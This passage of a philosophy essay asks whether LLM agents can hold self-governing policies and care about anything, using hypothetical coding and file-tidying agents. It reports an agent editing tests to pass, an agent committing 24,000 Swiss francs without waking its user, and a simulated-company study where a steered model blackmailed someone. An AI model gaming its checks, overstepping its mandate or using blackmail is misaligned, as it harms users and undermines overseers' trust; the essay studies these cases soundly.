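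An agent also must not hold the policy merely because it is useful. Suppose Priya replaced her rule with the opposite one, so that speed counted double. If the agent then edited tests as readily as it had once refused to, it would never have had a policy about speed in particular. It would have been following whatever was in the file, much as the nephew honoured his family as long as his uncle paid him.

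This makes the inclination to follow the file the more serious candidate. That inclination comes from training, in which developers rewarded the model for following instructions. This doesn't show that the model holds it only for the sake of reward, because the cause of an attitude can differ from its aim. A child whose parents gave her sweets for telling the truth, for example, may grow up honest without wanting sweets. So we can't tell from how a weighting arose whether an agent now holds it as a means to something else.

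Finally, the agent must have no other self-governing policy that conflicts with this one. Priya can compare her written rules with each other, but she can't easily compare them with a weighting that exists only in the model. Training may have given the model a strong tendency to finish tasks, which would conflict with the rule about speed. She also can't rely on the model's account of its own weightings. Arike and colleagues measured purchases and sales partly because models' reports of their goals may be inaccurate. For the same reason, it is unclear whether a trained weighting is transparent. A model that seems to value accuracy may instead be giving weight to whatever readers find convincing.

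| Condition | Entries on a goal stack | Written rules about reasons | Weightings from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives considerations a role in deliberation | Fails | Met | Met if the weighting is stable |
| Effective | Met while the agent keeps to the plan | Met for some models in some settings | Unclear, and varies with the setting |
| Transparent | Usually met | Usually met | Unclear |
| Reflexive | Fails | Unclear | Unclear |
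| Not merely useful | Fails for subgoals, unclear for the highest goal | Probably fails | Unclear |
| Satisfied | Does not arise | Unclear | Unclear |

### Which thing would be the agent

Bratman's argument for the authority of policies begins with a person who persists over time. In Priya's case, the agent could be the language model, a single run of it, or the model together with its files.

The same model may be working for thousands of people at once, negotiating for a buyer in one run and for the seller in another. If the model were the agent, it would be trying both to raise the price and to lower it. It could still have weightings that showed up in all its runs. But the model Priya uses on Wednesday is the same as it was on Monday roughly as a man's belief about whales is the same after thirty years. It has continuity but lacks the connectedness that Bratman requires, because nothing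 in it refers back to Monday's work or ahead to Friday's.

A single run has connectedness. On Monday the agent listed eleven uses of the old library and then worked through the list, so its later steps carried out the plan it had made earlier. But if the run is the agent, that agent ends when the scaffold clears the context, and Wednesday's agent takes over another agent's plan. Such an agent might govern itself for an hour, but nothing it does can be part of its own week-long planned activity.

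The model together with its files is the best candidate for having self-governing policies. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, hold that what an agent does always depends partly on its *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. The notes give Wednesday's run such a history, and they also refer to the next task.

However, the notes would work just as well if someone else had written them. Priya's colleague could finish the refunds himself on Thursday and leave a note for the agent to continue from. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, one company's model took over from another's and in some cases carried on its mistakes. A particular run wrote each of the agent's notes, but "partial refunds next" doesn't specify who is to carry it out, as Ruth's intention to post her letter does. In this respect, successive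 runs are more like the generations who built a cathedral than like one builder who worked on it for a week.

### Copies, edits and restarts

Suppose that on Wednesday Priya starts two copies from the same files. Both are connected to Tuesday's work in the same way, but two agents can't both be identical to one earlier agent. If a rule has authority because it helps to constitute a single agent over time, it is unclear which copy Tuesday's rule now has authority for. Copying is less of a problem for the looser version of Bratman's argument, on which policies help to organise an agent's activity. If the copies share a plan file and divide the remaining work, their activity may be well organised, but in the way that the two sisters' activity is when they move the piano. It isn't a problem that both copies have the same rule, since two people can also have the same policy.

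A different problem arises if Priya edits the rule on Tuesday night so that speed counts after all. In Wednesday's run, the agent follows the new rule and finds no conflict, because the old one is gone. At that moment the new rule may meet as many of Bratman's conditions as the old one did. If someone altered Ruth's policy about revenge while she slept, she would probably notice, since her memories and her other policies would still fit the old one. The coding agent might notice too if its notes recorded why it hadn't just edited the refund test, but Priya could also delete those notes.

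Bratman's conditions don't require anyone to have examined where her policies came from, so it isn't enough to object that Priya wrote the rule. The better objection is that the new rule has not yet connected or organised anything, because Tuesday's way of weighing considerations has no influence on Wednesday's. If Priya left the rule alone, it might come to do so over the following months, much as Samuel's policy about his Saturdays did over five years.

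If Wednesday's work went badly, she could also restore Tuesday's files and start again. A model's output is usually somewhat random, so the second attempt might go quite differently. Sartre's young man at least remembers in April what he decided in March, but the restored agent has no trace of the abandoned attempt, so it can't regret that attempt or learn from it. Bratman explains why Marta should stop at one glass by appealing to how she will later view her decision, and the agent has no later view of what it decided in the abandoned attempt.

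### For and against treating these systems as agents

The case for attributing planning agency begins with Bratman's definition of intention. He defines it by its function, and Priya's plan file served much of that function on Monday. The definition doesn't require a living body, and Bratman and colleagues explicitly included robots among the agents who have to reason with limited resources. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also don't make life or consciousness a condition of agency. They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, but that a model combined with memory, planning and the right tools might become one. They think that self-governance, in the sense of living by rules one has made for oneself, requires some form of consciousness, though Bratman's conditions don't include this requirement.

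Perrier and Bennett argue against treating these systems as normal agents. They say an agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same thing within and across sessions, and have reasonably consistent goals and actions. It is doubtful that language models meet these conditions, because they keep no state of their own, give different answers to the same question, and can respond very differently to a slight change of wording. Adding a record of earlier exchanges helps, but then the system's apparent persistence depends on whoever selects and summarises the record.

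Randomness and sensitivity to wording are matters of degree. People are also inconsistent, and GPT-5.1 kept to its goal under considerable pressure. The objection about the record is more serious for Priya's agent, because she can change what persists without its cooperation. But this is stronger evidence that the agent lacks control over its plans than that it has no plans. Similarly, a man who relies on his wife to keep his diary still has plans.

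Yao applies Bratman's theory to AI agents to decide who should pay when they cause harm, and denies that they have any normative commitments. On this view, they create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, in which the user believes that he and the system share a plan. Yao mostly asserts this. An agent that finds two incompatible steps in its plan and repairs them does behave as though consistency were a requirement, but it may only have learned that plans usually look consistent.

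One of Yao's cases shows that an agent can do a lot of first-order planning without a suitable policy about reasons. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking engagement, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs to sponsor the event. The sponsorship was a means to the end he had given it, and means-end coherence requires an agent to find means. A friend doing him the same favour would have treated the price as a reason to wake him.

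## What a planning system without caring would lack

A friend might wake Heyneman because he cares about him, or because he has a policy of treating other people's money as a reason for caution. Heyneman would get the same phone call either way. So the agent's mistake over Davos doesn't show that it needed to care about anything, since a better policy would have been enough to prevent it.

Suppose a later agent, the planner, has much better policies that meet all of Bratman's conditions, but it cares about nothing. Farid, who runs a history department's office, tells it to tidy a shared folder of 40,000 files, and it does this competently for weeks.

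### Intentional systems and agents

Helm would deny that the planner is a genuine agent. Genuine agents do things because they find them worth doing, which on his view means caring about them. He contrasts genuine agents with *mere intentional systems*, such as chess-playing computers, which pursue goals and choose suitable means but don't care about anything. A chess program may give up a bishop to save its queen, but winning doesn't matter to it.

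The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar charge in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979). Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) quote his best-known sentence, "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, lecture notes on the paper, retells his story about a friend whose pet rat was frightened by a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. Any movement might have crushed it, so she "very sheepishly" let down her jeans in front of passers-by and pulled it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful". Haugeland argued that a translator had to appreciate how embarrassing the incident was to choose the right one, and that this requires a sense of oneself that such incidents can hurt.

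Others describe agency without mentioning caring. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine language models' internal representations and dispositions to act to assess whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions. Even Perrier and Bennett, who doubt that language-model agents qualify, set a minimum standard that mentions plans, practical reasoning and intentional states but not caring. For van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, an agent is a system that things can be *up to*, and what it does depends partly on what it has learned as an individual. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but it isn't up to a Mars rover whether it explores.

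The chess program doesn't help us choose between these views, because both can explain why it isn't an agent. Helm can say that it doesn't care, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil can say that people have prescribed what it does. The planner is a better test because it has policies about what to count as a reason, and its past work affects what it does next. If it still isn't an agent, it must lack something that caring would supply. Caring might give it an ability, or might only change what its states are.

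### Final ends of its own

Frankfurt imagines a person who wants each thing only for the sake of something else. He could stay busy, but he would never feel that he had achieved anything. Frankfurt thinks love supplies the ends at which such a series of goals stops. The planner loves nothing, so it seems to have only means. It sorts the minutes to put the folder in order, and it puts the folder in order because Farid told it to.

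In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that language models are not autonomous agents, partly because they don't generate their own norms or goals. *Machine Intentions* discusses a similar doubt about robots, that a Mars rover's actions merely extend its designer's agency because its design ties it to his intentions. By this reasoning, Farid and the planner's developers are the ones tidying the folder, through the planner.

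An end can be a person's own even if it came from someone else. People get many of their ends from their parents, and Frankfurt says that a person's present effort to define and manage himself matters, not how he came to be as he is. Also, not all of the planner's policies can be mere means, because Bratman's conditions exclude policies that an agent holds only for their usefulness. Suppose the planner gives great weight to whether people can find their own records, and not for the sake of approval or reward. Then nothing further in its deliberation explains why it does so.

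The planner need not lack the ability to continue when it finishes a task. An archivist who cared about records would look in the next cupboard. The planner might stop, but its policy gives it a reason to look in the next folder, and it can do so if its software lets it start work without a request.

It is still unclear whether the planner's attitude amounts to a *concern*, which Bratman's notion of an end requires. Dutiful Nora had no feelings about her brother but was determined to help him, and it seems natural to say that his good was one of her ends. If so, the planner's lack of feelings doesn't by itself show that it has no ends.

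### The only copy of a thesis

Farid's rules cover minutes, invoices, photographs and duplicates. They don't mention theses, but they let the planner delete other clutter to free up space. In a folder called "misc", the planner finds a 310-page document, "draft7", which nobody has opened for fourteen months. It is the only copy of the doctoral thesis of Jonas, a student who has been ill and whose laptop was stolen.

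A secretary who cared about the students would probably hesitate over the file before she thought about any rule. On Seidman's account, caring about people includes a disposition to notice facts that bear on them. Farid can't replace this disposition with a longer list of rules, because he can't foresee every case. Next week the file might be the only recording of a dead colleague's voice. Haugeland made a similar point about common sense. People who read "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" understand that "it" means the raincoat, but it is very hard to predict which piece of common sense a sentence will require.

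The best reply is that a policy can protect the thesis without mentioning theses. The planner might give great weight to any loss a person couldn't undo. Suppose it puts the chance that "draft7" is somebody's only copy at 5 per cent, and scores such a loss at −1,000 and the freed space at 1. Deleting the file then has an expected score of 1 − 50, or −49, while leaving it alone scores 0, so the planner leaves it and asks Farid.

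This helps only if something prompts the planner to do the sum. It can't investigate 40,000 files, so something has to lead it to check this one. Caring does that for the secretary, but training might do it for the planner, since language models learn from a lot of writing by people who did care about such things. Barandiaran and Almendros note that researchers have declared the Winograd schema challenge, a well-known test of common sense, obsolete. They also say that language models can explain jokes, though with notable limitations.

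According to the Lancaster notes, Haugeland's own test was whether a machine could use a text to answer the questions that competent people could answer from it. A system that has never felt embarrassed might pass this test and choose the right German word. If current language models don't care about anything, his charge looks increasingly doubtful as a prediction of what uncaring machines couldn't do.

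*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) makes the charge differently. It draws on Martin Heidegger to argue that a being can understand only if it has the kind of care that discloses a world and the capacity to take responsibility. On this view, the planner wouldn't understand what a thesis is even if it never deleted one. The claim is about what the planner's states are, so evidence that it reliably protects files wouldn't refute it.

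Alertness is an ability, so Farid could test for it. He could hide twenty irreplaceable files that no rule covers and see how many the planner spares. If it did as well as the secretary, it would not lack alertness. But on Seidman's account it would then also have much of what caring consists of, because it would reliably notice what bore on Jonas and treat that as a reason to act. Seidman would find it hard to describe a system that was fully alert to what matters and cared about none of it, though he could still ask whether the planner responded to reasons for fear and relief.

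### A reason to repair the plan

The planner decides to put the thesis in the university archive. On Wednesday it learns that the archive has stopped taking deposits, so its plan no longer has a means to its end. It can restore coherence either by finding another archive or by giving up the plan, and means-end coherence doesn't favour either option. Stability favours leaving plans alone, but this plan can't go ahead as it stands. A secretary who cares about Jonas, by contrast, will look for somewhere else to put the thesis, such as the library.

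The planner's policies can give it a reason to do the same. Suppose that under them, Jonas's having his thesis adds 5 points and the trouble of finding another archive subtracts 2. Repairing the plan then scores 3 and dropping it scores 0.

A critic may ask why the planner doesn't drop the policy instead, since without it nothing would score 5. The policy endorses its own effectiveness, so while the planner has the policy, it has a reason to keep it. Once the planner had dropped the policy, it might have no motive to readopt it. But caring has the same limit. While Nora loves her brother, she will resist becoming indifferent to him, but if she became wholly indifferent, her former love would give her no motive to revive it.

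However, caring may be harder to lose than a policy. If Nora gave up a policy of helping her brother, she would still lie awake on icy nights, and her fear would make her reconsider. The planner has no such fear to make it reconsider a policy it has given up. Developers could reduce this difference in ability by giving the planner several policies that support one another.

### Nothing to lose

Suppose the planner deletes the thesis after all. Jonas loses four years' work, and Farid can't sleep. The planner's plan has failed and it records an error, but it isn't obvious that anything has gone badly *for the planner*.

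Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that good and bad states have stakes for a system itself only if it has a body to regulate. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a language model's own activity doesn't directly affect it. *Desire homuncularism* connects "real caring" with having a personal stake, and goes further, claiming that whatever genuinely cares must have component parts that care. If this requirement also applies to those parts, it leads to an endless series of caring parts within parts. If some parts can care without having caring parts, the requirement doesn't hold for everything that cares.

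The best defense of the planner is that it can judge the deletion a failure by its own standards. It can conclude that it gave too little weight to an irreversible loss, and give more weight to the next one. This serves many of the practical purposes of regret, but it doesn't make the failure a loss to the planner.

Farid might try to give the system something to lose by cutting its computing time by a tenth after every complaint. If it needed that time for its plans, it would have a reason to avoid complaints. But a removal man who has to pay for breakages also has something to lose, and he needn't care about the piano. An injury to Nora's brother would be a loss to her because she cares about him, not because it would deprive her of something else. A system could therefore have stakes of its own and still not care about Jonas.

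So the planner does seem unable to suffer loss, and this is a fact about the nature of its states. It matters to whether anyone could harm the planner by wrecking its plans, but less to whether the planner's actions are its own. Dutiful Nora wouldn't feel her brother's death as a loss, yet when she followed her policy of helping him, her actions seemed to be her own.

### A routine that restores a fading goal

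On Frankfurt's account, it is hard to maintain that the planner cares about nothing. Suppose its software includes a routine that assigns a strength of 1 to the goal of keeping students' work safe. The strength falls by a tenth of its current value at each step in which the planner does something else. Whenever it drops below 0.5, as it does after seven such steps, the routine puts the goal back at the head of the plan, resets its strength to 1, and records the neglect as an error. The routine stops when the work is safe.

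This nearly fits the wording of Frankfurt's definition of caring as wanting to go on wanting something. But the routine involves no fear, relief or grief, so it isn't caring on Jaworska's account or Helm's.

Frankfurt can't rely much on the word "feel" when he writes that we "feel it as a lapse" when we neglect what we care about, because he thinks feelings aren't essential even to love. He would do better to say that the routine merely happens in the planner. If a surgeon put a device in a man's brain that revived his wish to count lampposts whenever it faded, the man wouldn't thereby care about lampposts, because the commitment to go on counting them wouldn't be his.

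Requiring that the commitment in caring already be the person's own deals with the bare routine, but it makes the explanation circular if caring is supposed to explain which motives are his own. It also doesn't deal with a planner that has a self-governing policy in favour of the routine, because the routine is then no more alien to the planner than an alarm clock is to the man who sets it. Frankfurt could reply that the planner, like an insect, can't step back from its impulses, but the planner does have policies about which of its motives to act on.

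We therefore have to either accept that the planner cares or reject the definition. Dutiful Nora is a human being with the same structure, and it seemed more natural to call her loyal than to say that she cared. By the same standard, the planner is steadfast but doesn't care. The case counts against Frankfurt's definition as an account of what people ordinarily mean by caring, but not against his view that such a commitment can make a motive one's own. Anyone who thinks that Nora does care about her brother should say the same of the planner, or explain why it matters that she is human.

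### Emotion-like states in language models

The emotional accounts require more than a routine of this kind, and recent research suggests that language models may have some of it. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes how researchers at Anthropic had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average for the other emotions. The result is a *vector*, a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to an emotion such as desperation. The vectors differed most along a dimension that correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions are.

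The researchers could then *steer* the model by strengthening or weakening a vector as it worked. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a test in a simulated company where the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone. It did so 22 per cent of the time without steering, 72 per cent when steered toward more desperation and less calm, and never when steered the opposite way.

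Other studies also find that such states affect what models do. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced circuits for six basic emotions and used them to control the emotional tone of a model's text. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), steering changed decisions across several model families and games. The changes didn't carry over predictably from one model to another, and in some games they went against what people would expect of the emotion. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that ordinary emotional context, without steering, can alter parts of an agent's behaviour over a series of decisions.

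None of this shows that the emotions belong to the model. The Anthropic researchers found no significant set of vectors reserved for the Assistant, the character the model plays when answering users. The model used the same vectors for users and for people in stories. Similarly, a novelist uses one idea of desperation for all her characters, and that idea can affect every sentence she writes without her being desperate.

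Goldenberg and Gross think that the vectors represent emotional concepts and are not emotions. Human fear doesn't have one consistent pattern in the brain, and it reorganises a person's thinking by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions. They argue that a language model can't do this, because its computation has the same structure every time it produces a piece of text. That doesn't follow, because a fixed procedure can still give more weight to some words than to others. Researchers would have to measure whether steering towards fear narrows what the model takes into account.

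Another approach is to ask the models. Ren and colleagues gave 56 models pairs of experiences, many of them transcripts of conversations written as though the model had taken part, and asked which had made the model "more happy / less sad". They also asked the models to rate single experiences from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.47, and it was higher for more capable models. Williams, who also assesses this work, argues that existing tests of this kind don't adequately separate pleasant and unpleasant states from preferences, judgements of value, or playing a role. For example, a model could say that comforting a widow made it less happy than planning a party because it would expect a person to feel that way.

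Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided such questions. With all steering off, they had models write six short passages about each of two zones with meaningless names. They then processed the same passages again, steering the model towards a good or bad state only during the parts about one zone. They turned the steering off before asking the model to choose a zone, but the model still had the stored results of that processing. The words were identical in every condition, yet the steering shifted the choice in proportion to its strength. The effect was robust in five of the seven models tested.

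The shift was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. It also affected the model's predictions about what a third person, who had visited neither zone, would choose. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models seem to represent the state as a property of the zone, not as a record of how they themselves felt there. So the state is about something, but it is more like thinking a restaurant is good than caring about a friend.

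One of their results comes closer to showing a model with something at stake. When they let OLMo-2-32B control its own steering, it regularly removed a negative state but didn't tend to give itself the positive one. It removed the negative state more often when the steering was stronger, and more often than it removed steering in random directions. But a person can want to be rid of a headache without caring about anything else, so this doesn't show that the model cares about anything beyond its own state.

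### From passing states to a pattern

Nora's caring has lasted for most of her life. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) looked for traces of a user's emotion in two small models while they wrote replies of up to 512 tokens. Traces of anger and fear lasted longest, while those of joy and surprise soon faded. The study tracked the user's emotion rather than any concern of the model's, and over a few hundred words at most.

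But caring doesn't require a continuous state. The planner would need only a lasting disposition to have suitable states whenever something happened to Jonas. Its notes might help sustain this disposition by giving each new session a record of who he is and what has happened to his thesis. The disposition's dependence on the notes would be a poor objection, because Nora's love for her brother also depends on her memory.

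Focus is a harder requirement. On Helm's account, the planner's states would have to fit together because they were all for Jonas's sake. Farid could test this with two students, Jonas and Mira, whose files are equally valuable. The planner would have worked on Jonas's behalf for months and only just come across Mira's name. Farid would then give it dry log entries, so that emotional language couldn't produce the result. One entry records a failed backup of a student's thesis, and a later one records a successful second attempt.

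If the planner cares about Jonas, the first entry should produce something like alarm when the thesis is his, and lead it to check his other files. The second should produce something like relief. News that he had passed his examination should produce something like gladness, even though no file was in danger. The same events in Mira's life should have less effect. If the planner reacted equally to both students, it might care about students in general, but this wouldn't be evidence that it cared about Jonas in particular. And if the states appeared just as strongly when it read a story about a student it had nothing to do with, they would probably be representations of what people feel.

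Zare adds conditions for an emotional episode to belong to an agent instead of merely occurring in a system. Besides a body to regulate, the system needs enough continuity for its episodes to form a history, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. The planner could have a version of both the continuity and the self-model. Suppose it recorded that it had felt no alarm when Jonas's backup failed, treated this as a lapse, and became more watchful. That would go beyond the goal-restoring routine, because the planner would hold its emotional responses, as well as its goals, to a standard.

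Goldenberg and Gross would probably accept such a system if its states also produced a sustained reorganisation of its thinking. They don't require a body or conscious feeling. Helm might not, because he takes emotions to be "felt evaluations", in which the feeling and the evaluation are inseparable. Farid's log entries could show that the planner's states had the right causes, effects and focus, but not that it felt anything.
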